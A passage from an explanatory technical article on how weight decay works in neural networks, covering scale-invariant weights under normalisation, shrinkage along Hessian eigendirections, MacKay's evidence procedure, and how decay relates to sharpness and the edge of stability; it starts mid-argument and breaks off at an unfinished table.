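The correction is the gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by the current uncertainty about the weight, so weights with more uncertain values take larger steps. Aitchison shows that Adam's rescaling is a special case of this rule. The factor 1 − ηλ shrinks the weight at the prediction stage, before the gradient comes in, so it is not multiplied by the uncertainty and the decay is decoupled. An L2 penalty would instead shrink weights more strongly when their values are more uncertain.

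If no data arrived, a weight that followed the drift rule would end up with a normal distribution of mean zero and variance q/(2ηλ), where q is the variance of the noise added at each step. With ηλ = 0.00003, a standard deviation of 0.2 for the weight would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0015 per step. The width of this Gaussian therefore depends on q and η as well as λ. It also describes how the target moves during training, whereas the prior in the MAP derivation describes the weights before any data arrive.

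The evidence for this account is modest. The account explains why decoupled decay is a natural choice, but it assumes Gaussian drift and an approximate likelihood without deriving either from a network. In Aitchison's experiments, the optimisers he built on it did better than other adaptive methods, including AdamW, but gradient descent on small batches often did better than all of them.

### Weights whose size does not matter

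Normalisation layers are a problem for the Gaussian reading even under plain gradient descent. Batch normalisation takes the total input to a neuron, subtracts its mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. If we double all the weights coming into the neuron, its total input doubles, but so do the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged. Layer normalisation does the same across the neurons of a layer for a single example, so we have to double the layer's whole weight matrix to leave the result unchanged. In both cases, the weights are scale-invariant.

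Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what this does to the penalty. For a scale-invariant group of weights w and any positive number α,

L(αw) + (λ/2)‖αw‖² = L(w) + (λ/2)α²‖w‖²

Multiplying the weights w by a small positive factor α makes the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² as small as we like without changing the network's output. If ‖w‖ = 10 and λ = 0.0005, the penalty is 0.025, and shrinking the weights a hundredfold reduces it to 0.0000025. The penalised loss therefore has no minimiser, and the MAP estimate does not exist, because shrinking any nonzero weights further always lowers the loss, while at exactly zero the normalisation would divide by zero.

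The penalty strength λ also has no effect when we average over the whole posterior. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight makes all directions of w equally likely, whatever that variance is. The function depends only on the direction, so changing the variance through λ does not change the posterior over functions.

Decay still affects training, through the steps that the optimiser takes. Write g̃ for the gradient at the point with the same direction as w but norm 1. Two facts follow from scale invariance. The gradient at w is g̃/‖w‖, because the same change of direction requires a longer move when the weights are larger. And the gradient is at right angles to w, because moving along w does not change the loss. By Pythagoras, a gradient step therefore always lengthens w:

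‖w‖² increases by η²‖g̃‖²/‖w‖²

The decay step shortens it:

‖w‖² decreases by about 2ηλ‖w‖²

The two effects cancel at the equilibrium norm:

‖w‖⁴ = η‖g̃‖²/(2λ)

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ‖g̃‖ = 1, the equilibrium norm is about 3.2. The penalty alone would shrink the weights towards zero, and only the finite size of the gradient steps prevents this.

Each step changes the function only by turning the direction of w. A gradient step on w with learning rate η turns it as far as a step on the unit vector w/‖w‖ with learning rate η/‖w‖², called the effective learning rate. In the example it is 0.01. If we quadruple λ, the equilibrium value of ‖w‖² falls from 10 to 5 and the effective learning rate doubles to 0.02. In general, the effective learning rate at equilibrium is √(2ηλ)/‖g̃‖, so stronger decay makes the network change faster. Without decay, ‖w‖ keeps growing and the effective learning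 rate falls toward zero.

Van Laarhoven gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as proportional to √(η/λ), but dividing η by his equilibrium value of ‖w‖² yields √(ηλ). His experiments agree with the corrected formula. He trained a small batch-normalised network on CIFAR-10 with many values of η and λ, and the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, which keeps ηλ constant. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after every update, the effect of λ on test error almost disappeared, except at the largest values of λ.

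Wang and Aitchison proved a similar result for AdamW. Suppose we double λ in a fully scale-invariant network, halve both the learning rate and the starting weights, and double the small constant in Adam's denominator. The weights are then half as large throughout training, but the network computes the same function at every step. Under the Gaussian reading, the doubled λ would express a stronger prior belief in small weights, yet training produces the same function.

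### Three mechanisms in one set of experiments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested how decay improves accuracy under different optimisers. On CIFAR-100, a photo dataset with 100 classes, decay raised the accuracy of ResNet32, a batch-normalised network, from 73.6% to 77.7% under gradient descent. Decay could limit the function directly only in the last layer, which had no batch normalisation. Applying decay to that layer alone made little difference, whereas applying it only to the batch-normalised layers gave most of the benefit.

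They then trained a network without decay and, after each pass through the data, rescaled each layer to the norm it had at the same point in a run with decay. The rescaling copies the effective learning rate without changing the network's predictions. This closed almost all of the gap in accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. They suggest that a higher effective learning rate helps because it adds noise to training, which acts as a regulariser. These results are strong evidence that, for gradient descent and Adam with batch normalisation, decay works mainly by raising the effective learning rate.

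The second mechanism appeared under K-FAC, an optimiser that multiplies the gradient by the approximate inverse of a curvature matrix C. Decoupled decay then acts approximately like a penalty on wᵀCw, which extends Loshchilov and Hutter's result to rescalings that mix the weights. Zhang and colleagues calculated this penalty for one version of C. In a one-weight network f(x) = wx, C is the average of x², so the penalty is the average of (wx)², the squared output. In a deeper linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, the penalty is proportional to the squared size of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A smaller Jacobian means a smoother output, so here decay does favour simple functions, in the sense of smooth ones.

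The proof covers only linear networks, but measurements on non-linear networks are consistent with it. In VGG16, weight decay reduced the squared Jacobian norm from 498 to 51 under K-FAC and from 564 to 142 under gradient descent. In ResNet32, it reduced the norm from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC and from 2,765 to 1,074 under gradient descent. Without batch normalisation or data augmentation, weight decay raised VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points under K-FAC and by 1.7 under gradient descent.

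The third mechanism applies to K-FAC with batch normalisation, where the other two should not work. Rescaling the weights does not change the Jacobian, and K-FAC's curvature matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/‖w‖², which cancels the change in the effective learning rate. But practical versions of K-FAC add a small constant, the damping, to the curvature matrix before inverting it. If the weight norm grows tenfold, the damping becomes 100 times larger relative to the curvature, and K-FAC becomes more like an ordinary gradient method. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

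Only the second of these mechanisms resembles a preference for simple functions. It penalises the sensitivity of the output, which a Gaussian prior on the weights does not measure.

### Which weights of a transformer are scale-invariant

Most of the experiments above used image classifiers with batch normalisation in nearly every layer. A transformer, by contrast, keeps a running vector for each word, and each layer adds its output to that vector. In the most common design, each layer applies layer normalisation to its input, and the vector is normalised once more before the final output matrix turns it into scores for the next word. We can apply the definition of scale invariance to this design, ignoring the small constants inside the normalisation and scaling any bias terms along with the matrices.

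| Weights multiplied by α | Effect | Scale-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key matrix, which determine how much attention each word pays to the others | Attention scores change by a factor of α | No, unless the design also normalises queries and keys |
| Value matrix or output matrix of one attention layer | The layer adds α times as much to the running vector | No, unless the design normalises the layer's output before adding it |
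| Output matrix of one feed-forward layer | The layer adds α times as much to the running vector | No, with the same exception |
| Embedding matrix, which supplies the starting vector | The starting vector changes size relative to what the layers add | No |
| Embedding matrix and all layers' output matrices together | The whole running vector changes by α, and normalisation removes the factor | Yes, if the final output matrix is separate from the embedding |
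| Final output matrix | The scores change by a factor of α, so predictions become more or less confident | No |

In the common design, no single matrix is scale-invariant, but scaling all the matrices that write to the running vector by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. So when decay shrinks them all together, it doesn't restrict the function and affects only how fast their combined direction changes. Decay can still restrict the function by shrinking one layer's output relative to the others.

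The penalty on the query and key matrices also constrains the function the network computes. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the attention scores unchanged, but shrinking both makes the scores smaller and spreads attention more evenly. The final output matrix is the clearest case, since smaller weights there make predictions less confident.

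## Which directions in weight space the penalty shrinks

Near a minimum of the loss, an L2 penalty shrinks the weights most along the flat directions and hardly at all along the sharp ones. This holds under plain gradient descent, for weights whose size affects the output.

### Shrinkage near a minimum

Let w* be a minimum of the unpenalised loss. The slope there is zero, so close to w* the loss is roughly a bowl whose shape depends only on the Hessian. If we measure positions along the Hessian's principal directions, each direction contributes its own term:

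L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½h₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + ½h₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …

Here w_i is the component of the weight vector along direction i, which usually mixes many individual weights. Rotating the axes does not change the sum of squared weights, so the penalty keeps its form and we can minimise the penalised loss one direction at a time. The slope along direction i is zero where

h_i(w_i − w_i*) + λw_i = 0

and therefore

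w_i = h_i/(h_i + λ) × w_i*

The penalty shrinks each component of the unpenalised solution w* by its own factor. Kang's *Regularization for Deep Learning* gives the same factor, and Princeton University's *Regularization I* gives the result in matrix form as (H + λI)⁻¹Hw*, where H is the Hessian and I the identity matrix. In the earlier example with L(w) = (w − 3)² and λ = 0.5, the curvature is 2, so the factor is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 and the weight settles at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

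Suppose that λ = 0.1 and that the unpenalised minimum has a component of 1 along each of three directions with very different curvatures.

| Curvature h_i | Factor h_i/(h_i + λ) | Rise in the unpenalised loss | Curvature of the penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.101 |

The penalty removes 99% of the weight along the flattest direction, which the data barely constrain, and 1% along the sharpest, and these two changes raise the loss by the same small amount. Glowacki's statement that "weight decay suppresses sharp directions" is therefore backwards if it refers to the weight vector.

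The last column bears on the other reading of that claim, that decay leads to flatter solutions. The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the sharpness of the penalised loss rises from 10 to 10.1. The sharpness of the unpenalised loss stays at 10, because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. Trained networks can still end up at flatter points with decay, but only because the curvature of their loss varies with the weights.

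The shrinkage also takes time. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the resting point along direction i by 1 − η(h_i + λ). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weight along a completely flat direction takes about 20,000 steps to shrink by 63%, so a shorter run leaves more weight there than the formula predicts.

Stopping training early without a penalty has a similar effect if the weights start near zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps of gradient descent from zero recover 100%, 63% and 1% of the three components, compared with 99%, 50% and 1% under the penalty. MacKay (1992) pointed out this similarity in *Bayesian Interpolation* and preferred the penalty as more robust and repeatable.

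### The effective number of parameters

The sum of the shrinkage factors is the effective number of parameters:

γ = h₁/(h₁ + λ) + h₂/(h₂ + λ) + …

In the example, γ is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5, out of 3 actual parameters. The measure predates its use in neural networks, and Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trace it to a 1979 paper on fitting smooth curves.

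If L is the average negative log-likelihood, each factor h_i/(h_i + λ) is also the fraction by which the data reduce the variance along that direction. The prior variance is 1/(λN) and the posterior variance is 1/(N(h_i + λ)), so the reduction is 99%, 50% and 1% in the three directions. The closer the factor is to one, the more the data, rather than the prior, determine the weight along that direction.

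This reduces complexity in the sense that the fit can absorb less noise. MacKay shows that a fit to noisy data typically absorbs about one unit of noise for every well-determined parameter, so lowering γ from 3 to 1.5 halves the amount it can absorb. But all three weights are still there, and nothing in the formula removes a neuron or lowers the rank of a matrix. As long as the curvatures stay the same, a larger λ lowers γ, so this kind of simplification follows from the definition of γ.

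The function a network computes may barely change when weight decay shrinks its weights along flat directions. Maddox and colleagues trained a small classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, or half the weight norm, along the 500 flattest directions didn't change the label the classifier gave any point. Moving them 0.1 along the three sharpest directions shifted the decision boundary substantially. If weight along a flat direction doesn't affect the function, removing it shortens the weight vector without making the function simpler.

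Maddox and colleagues also found that γ can predict performance on new data. They trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Among those wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, γ closely followed the test loss, even though it was computed from the training data alone. Wider networks had a lower γ despite having more weights. Because the experiment varied width and not λ, it supports γ as a measure of complexity but does not show that decay improves a network by lowering γ.

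### What decay does to noise

Krogh and Hertz show when the shrinkage helps linear networks on new data. They train one linear network on examples labeled by another, the teacher, which has weights u. Their loss is summed over the examples, so λ and h_i in this subsection refer to the summed loss.

Without decay, gradient descent recovers the teacher's weight along every direction with positive curvature. Along directions where no training input has a component, the weight keeps its random starting value unless decay removes it. The data contain no information about the teacher's weight there, so zero is the best guess on average, and any leftover weight adds its square to the expected error.

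Suppose next that every target contains a random error with variance s². Fitting these errors pulls the weights away from the teacher's, and it pulls them furthest along flat directions, where a large change in the weights makes only a small difference to the fit. Hanada describes the typical result as many parameters with large values that nearly cancel and lower the training error a little. In Krogh and Hertz's model, the average squared error of the weight along direction i is

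(λ²u_i² + s²h_i)/(h_i + λ)²

The term with u_i² comes from shrinking the correct weight, and the term with s² comes from the noise. With u_i = 1 and s² = 0.2, decay has very different effects along three directions:

| Curvature h_i | Squared error without decay | Squared error with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.995 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the flat directions, where an unpenalised fit would greatly amplify the noise. Weight decay keeps the error there near 1, the same as a weight of zero would give.

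Setting the derivative of the error with respect to λ to zero gives the best value:

λ = s²/u_i²

The curvature cancels, so one value of λ suits all directions if the teacher's weights are of similar size along each. Krogh and Hertz replace u_i² by the mean squared teacher weight. Dividing by N to return to an averaged loss then gives the best λ for this model, which is exactly the λ implied by a Gaussian prior whose variance σ² is the mean squared teacher weight.

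The benefit of decay depends on the new inputs. In Krogh and Hertz's model, these vary equally in every direction, so directions in which the training data did not vary still affect predictions at test time. In Maddox and colleagues' experiment, flat directions hardly affected the predictions. Decay along flat directions can improve a network only if weights that had no effect on its predictions for the training inputs affect its predictions for new ones.

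### Choosing the width of the prior from the data

Krogh and Hertz's best λ depends on the noise and the true weights, which are usually unknown. MacKay's evidence procedure estimates it from the training data, using a framework that he credits to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. For each candidate prior variance σ², it asks how probable the observed data are when we average over all the weights that the prior allows:

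p(D | σ²) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w | σ²) dw

This quantity is the evidence for σ². A very narrow prior has low evidence because none of the weights it allows fit the data. A very wide prior allows a good fit, but most of its probability goes to weights that fit badly.

For a model with a single weight, the evidence is roughly the likelihood of the best fit times the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's, which MacKay calls the Occam factor. If the posterior has width 0.1, widening the prior from 2 to 20 cuts the factor from 0.05 to 0.005. MacKay says the factor measures the complexity of a model's predictions, as opposed to algorithmic complexity, which is the length of a program. The factor also favours models whose weights need little precision, much as Schmidhuber's argument for flat regions does.

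If the loss is quadratic, the evidence is highest where

σ² = (w₁² + w₂² + …)/γ, or equivalently λ = γ/(N(w₁² + w₂² + …))

The weights here are those of the MAP estimate. The prior variance should therefore equal the mean squared weight, but with the sum of squares divided by γ, the number of well-determined parameters, rather than by the total, since the prior has already pulled the rest close to zero. Both sides of the formula depend on λ, so MacKay uses it as an update rule. Each round trains with the current λ, computes γ and the squared weights, and uses them to set a new λ. In the three-direction example with N = 10, the squared weights sum to 1.23 and γ is 1.5, so the rule raises λ from 0.1 to 0.122. After further rounds, λ settles at about 0.123.

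A similar rule estimates the noise variance as the sum of squared training errors divided by N − γ rather than N, because the fit has already absorbed part of the noise.

MacKay says this first looked to him like choosing a prior after seeing the data. The correct Bayesian treatment averages over all values of σ², and he argues that using only the best value is a good approximation if the evidence has a sharp peak. *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, an early reply, did the averaging exactly. For W weights, the averaged prior is proportional to the sum of squared weights raised to the power −(W/2 + 1). This prior is not Gaussian, and its density is infinite where all weights are zero, so the MAP estimate is a useless network. The averaged posterior and MacKay's Gaussian can still put most of their probability in similar places, and predictions depend on where that probability lies.

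MacKay tested the procedure on 37 noisy points from a curve, which he fitted with 60 bump-shaped functions and an L2 penalty on their coefficients. Setting 1/σ² (which equals λN) to 6,000 flattened the curve too much, and a tiny value let it follow the noise. The evidence was highest at 2.5, with an interval of 1.3 to 5.0. He also measured the error on two test sets, each more than twice as large as the training set. The values of 1/σ² with the lowest test error lay on either side of 2.5 and differed by more than the width of the interval, so the evidence was a more precise guide than the test sets on this small problem.

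MacKay warns that with a poor prior, the λ with the highest evidence will often not be the one that generalises best. He says this happened in his companion paper on neural networks, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. That paper's abstract reports a good correlation between evidence and generalisation for models well matched to the problem. MacKay regards a mismatch as a sign that the prior should be changed.

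*Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes MacKay's entry in a 1993 competition to predict a building's energy use from the weather and the time. His networks had 28 separate decay coefficients, most of them each for the weights leaving a single input. He tuned all 28 from the training data to try to give irrelevant inputs strong decay. His entry won by a significant margin.

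When he continued training with only three coefficients, the error on validation data rose by 5 to 30% in most cases. On the competition's test data, the error rose from 64.7 to 71.2 for electricity and from 0.642 to 0.668 for cooling water, but fell from 0.532 to 0.495 for heating water. The evidence was hard to compute, so he ranked the finished networks by their validation error.

The procedure also needs the curvature of the loss in every direction. MacKay could compute it exactly for networks with a few hundred weights. According to *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024), estimating it from the full dataset takes too much computation even for moderately sized models and is essentially infeasible for large language models.

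### Where the quadratic picture fails

The shrinkage formula is least reliable where it predicts the largest changes. Along a flat direction, the penalty moves the weights almost to zero, far from the minimum where we measured the curvature. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) puts the limit at a distance of 1 from the minimum, beyond which higher-order terms dominate. This rule is rough because the distance depends on the units of the weights. In Maddox and colleagues' small classifier, the flattest directions stayed flat over a distance of 10. For non-linear networks, Krogh and Hertz claimed their result for the best λ only when the errors in the targets are small.

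Another difficulty is that training may not stop at a minimum. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) notes that the Hessian of a trained network is generally not positive definite, so the curvature is zero or negative along some directions. With λ = 0.1 and h = −0.05, the formula gives a factor of −1, which reverses the sign of the weight. With h = −0.2, the penalised loss has no minimum along that direction. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues but describes a linearised version of the network.

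A classifier may have no finite minimum w* to expand around, because once it classifies every training example correctly, it can usually keep lowering the cross-entropy by enlarging its weights. In networks with normalisation layers, the penalty instead shrinks scale-invariant weights without limit. Halving these weights quadruples the curvature in every direction, so γ changes although the function does not. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare γ only between networks with the same parameterisation.

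Krogh and Hertz also argued from the local analysis that a network with more weights than training examples should not generalise well, but modern networks of this kind often do.

The formula also changes with the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues' result for K-FAC means that, if the optimiser divides the gradient by the exact curvature, decoupled decay acts like a penalty of (λ/2)h_iw_i² along each direction. The shrinkage factor is then

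h_i/(h_i + λh_i) = 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, every component shrinks to 91% of its unpenalised value, whether its direction is sharp or flat.

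## Whether weight decay leads to flatter solutions

The claim that weight decay suppresses sharp directions can also mean that training with decay ends where the loss is flatter. Decay doesn't change the sharpness of a quadratic loss, so any such flattening must come from how a network's curvature varies with its weights.

Glowacki claims that weight decay leads to flatter solutions, but the paper's experiment does not vary decay. It compares two transformers that classify jets of particles. One has an extra penalty for changing its output under a random Lorentz boost, which transforms the jet to how a moving observer would see it. This network's largest Hessian eigenvalue was 8% of the other's, and the sum of its eigenvalues was 12%, at nearly the same accuracy. Both networks were trained with the same weight decay, λ = 0.0005, so the difference comes from the symmetry penalty and is not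 evidence about decay.

### Large weights flatten the cross-entropy loss

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that weight decay should make solutions sharper when the loss is cross-entropy. A classifier with one weight w and one training example shows why. It gives the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so its loss is −log p and the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p). Without decay, w keeps growing because a larger weight always lowers the loss, and the curvature falls toward zero. With λ = 0.01, w settles at 3.4, where the curvature is 0.03. With λ = 0.1, it settles at 1.6, where the curvature is 0.14.

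In a deeper network, the curvature also contains products of weights, which grow with the weights. Granziol argues that these products grow only polynomially while the other factor shrinks exponentially, so large weights flatten the loss once the loss is low.

He first tested this with logistic regression, a network without hidden layers, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. He trained the model's 7,850 weights for 1,000 passes through 45,000 images.

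| λ | Largest eigenvalue | Mean eigenvalue | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.26 | 0.0132 | 93.48% |
| 0.0001 | 14.17 | 0.0153 | 94.00% |
| 0.0005 | 15.84 | 0.0171 | 94.08% |

The penalty's curvature adds at most 0.0005 to each eigenvalue, too little to explain the rise. The loss is also convex, so the three runs did not end up in separate valleys.

Deeper networks gave the same result. For some of them Granziol reports the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. In a network with one hidden layer, decay raised this norm from 0.12 to 0.16 and MNIST accuracy from 94.4% to 96.7%. In PreResNet-164, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, decay raised the norm about 60-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.003, and validation accuracy from 73.1% to 77.4%.

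In the largest network, a WideResNet with 36.5 million weights, weight decay raised the largest eigenvalue almost 30-fold and validation accuracy by more than five percentage points. The eigenvalue ratio was nearly 1,000 when Granziol measured curvature with batch normalisation in prediction mode, which uses stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. Since the sharper network did better in every comparison, lower sharpness cannot be the reason decay helped in these experiments.

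### The edge of stability

Granziol measured sharpness at the end of training. How sharpness changes during training depends strongly on the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this for networks trained without weight decay in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data. Sharpness tended to rise steadily, which they call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228.

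At ordinary learning rates, curvature stops rising near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weights are more than 100 times as far from the minimum along that direction.

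A quadratic loss would then diverge, but neural networks usually recover. The bounces grow, the loss may spike, and then the sharpness stops rising and hovers at or just above 2/η. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300, the new value of 2/η. In this regime, the learning rate largely determines the sharpness.

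Weight decay should matter little here. It adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the sharpness of the unpenalised loss should level off at 2/η − λ instead of 2/η. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, that is 99.98 instead of 100.

Under cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops again near the end of training. Cohen and colleagues explain this drop the same way Granziol explains his results. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, its last layer's weights keep growing, which makes the predictions more confident and the loss flatter. Weight decay limits this growth, so we expect it to make the drop smaller. Squared error has a constant second derivative with respect to the network's output, so greater confidence does not flatten it.

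### What decay does at the edge

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, varied λ from 0.00001 to 0.03 in two small networks. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers and about 657,000 weights. The other was convolutional, applying the same small filters across the whole image, and had about 31,000 weights. Both used ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The researchers trained both networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error.

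In both networks, stronger decay slowed progressive sharpening and delayed the edge of stability. In the convolutional network, the sharpness still reached 2/η, but with strong decay it oscillated less around that value. In the fully connected network, the sharpness leveled off well below the expected threshold when λ was above a critical value. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, it settled at about 80 instead of 99.98, and six runs from different random starts gave nearly the same value. Test loss was no worse above the critical λ.

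Saether and colleagues explain this with a model of how the sharpness changes at each step. Write S for the sharpness and ∇S for the list of its slopes with respect to the weights. A step of gradient descent with decay moves the weights by −η∇L − ηλw, so to first order it changes S by

η(A − λc), where A = −∇L·∇S and c = w·∇S

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A is the rate at which moving downhill on the loss raises the sharpness, and it is positive during progressive sharpening. The global alignment term, c, is the rate at which the sharpness rises when all the weights grow in proportion. It is global because it depends on where the weights are relative to zero, while the usual analysis of the edge uses only the shape of the loss nearby. If c is positive, decay counteracts progressive sharpening, which explains why the sharpness rises more slowly.

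At the edge, the bounces matter too. Let x be the distance from the valley floor along the sharpest direction. Each step multiplies x by about 1 − η(S + λ), so the bounces keep a constant size when S = 2/η − λ. They also lower the sharpness by ½η‖∇S‖²x² per step. The sharpness stays at the edge if the bounces are just large enough to cancel the remaining push:

½‖∇S‖²x² = A − λc

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so no size of bounce satisfies the equation if c is larger than A/λ. The sharpness then settles lower, at the point where A = λc. With A = 1, this happens when c exceeds 1,000 for λ = 0.001 but only 50 for λ = 0.02, so it is much more likely with strong decay.

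The measurements fit the model. In the fully connected network with λ = 0.015, c rose above the critical value before the sharpness reached 2/η, while in the convolutional network c stayed below it throughout the sharpening phase. Saether and colleagues leave open why the architectures differ.

The model explains the damping less well. It predicts that oscillations in the sharpness shrink by 63% every 2/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 steps for the convolutional network with λ = 0.02. Entire runs took between 4,000 and 25,000 steps, so this seems too slow to account for the strong damping that appeared soon after the network reached the edge of stability.

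In the model, the bounces should also die out when the sharpness settles below the edge. With η = 0.02 and a sharpness of 80, each bounce should be about 40% smaller than the last. But in the fully connected network, from about step 7,000 onward, many individual steps raised the loss even though it kept falling overall. Saether and colleagues therefore warn that low sharpness does not mean training has become stable, and that the threshold from quadratic theory is an unreliable test of stability when there is weight decay. One possible cause is that ReLU neurons switch on and off between steps, which changes the curvature abruptly. Cohen and colleagues suggested this after seeing instability begin slightly below 2/η in some ReLU networks, but here the sharpness is about 20% below 2/η.

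The evidence comes from small networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, because measuring sharpness throughout training takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues report that with small random batches, the sharpness does not level off at any fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly.

### One function, many sharpnesses

Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. Suppose the output is w₁w₂, the target is 4 and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 4)². The weights (2, 2), (4, 1) and (8, 0.5) all fit perfectly. At a perfect fit, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which gives 8, 17 and about 64.

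The same rescaling works in ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this to prove that any minimum of a network with one hidden layer, unless its Hessian is zero, has an equivalent network whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large eigenvalue. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows similarly that the sharpness of a linear network can be arbitrarily high if one layer's weights are small enough. Equivalent networks do equally well on new data, so sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation.

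Granziol replies that rescaling changes the gradient just as much, yet gradient descent finds good solutions, and that nobody rescales the weights during training. His reply is reasonable for two networks trained in the same way, but weaker for comparisons between values of λ, because decay changes the scale of the weights, and that alone may cause part of any difference in sharpness.

The example is also the best case for the claim that decay flattens solutions. The sharpness at a perfect fit equals the squared weight norm, so the L2 penalty favours the flattest perfect fit, (2, 2). With λ = 0.1, both weights settle at about 1.97, and the sharpness is 7.7. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) studies products of any number of weights with an L2 penalty and proves that, for all but two values of the target, every global minimum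 has the same Hessian eigenvalues. The penalty therefore excludes lopsided solutions such as (8, 0.5), which have a larger weight norm. In the example, decay makes the solution flatter but barely changes the function, since the output moves only from 4 to 3.9.

### Sharpness on the unit sphere

Shrinking the weights of a scale-invariant network doesn't change its function, but the curvature of the loss is proportional to 1/‖w‖², so weight decay raises the ordinary sharpness. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, therefore measure spherical sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the weights are rescaled to norm 1.

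Weight decay can provably lower the spherical sharpness through the effective learning rate. Once the network nearly fits its training data, the gradients are small, so decay shrinks the weights. The effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², then rises until it reaches 2 divided by the spherical sharpness, which is the edge of stability for the direction of the weights. The direction starts to bounce across the valley in the loss, and each pair of bounces moves it slightly along the valley floor toward lower spherical sharpness.

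Suppose that η = 0.1 and the spherical sharpness is 100. The edge is then at ‖w‖² = 5, where the ordinary sharpness is 100/5 = 20, which equals 2/η. If the spherical sharpness falls by 80%, to 20, the edge moves to ‖w‖² = 1, where the ordinary sharpness is still 20.

The proof assumes full-batch gradient descent, a small ηλ, weights that are all scale-invariant, and a connected surface of minima. It also needs steps of finite size, because in the limit of infinitely small steps, decay changes only how fast the direction of the weights moves, and the flattening disappears. For linear regression with batch normalisation, Lyu and colleagues proved that this process ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm, which is also where a slight L2 penalty would lead without normalisation.

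They tested the prediction on a scale-invariant version of VGG-11, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The network fitted all the training images after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling, and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy rose to 84.3%. Without decay, test accuracy stayed at 66.4%. Decay helped this network, but most of the gain came after training became unstable, a phase the theorem does not cover.

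If decay is too strong, the same mechanism disrupts training. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, trained a transformer with 187 million weights using λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and found that the training loss jumped suddenly more often as λ increased. Under strong decay, small MNIST networks with batch or layer normalisation had such jumps, but matching networks without normalisation did not. In a normalised five-layer network, stronger decay also led to a larger top eigenvalue at the end of training.

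Li and colleagues derived a minimum norm for each scale-invariant group of weights, below which gradient descent becomes unstable. This minimum is √(ηρ/2), where ρ is the group's top curvature multiplied by its squared norm. In the example above, the minimum is about 2.2. When they replaced the top curvature with the curvature along the gradient, the limit matched the timing of the jumps in small networks.

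Scale invariance also complicates Granziol's results. His WideResNet uses batch normalisation, so a weight norm five times smaller would by itself make most of its curvature 25 times larger, close to the gap he measured. Less confident predictions would also raise the curvature, and his comparison does not separate these effects. Logistic regression has no normalisation, so the loss function is the only explanation there.

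### Why the experiments disagree

The term c in Saether and colleagues' model explains much of the disagreement. At each step, weight decay changes the sharpness by −ηλc, so it reduces sharpness where c is positive and increases it where c is negative.

| Setting | Effect of shrinking all weights in proportion | Finding with stronger decay |
|---|---|---|
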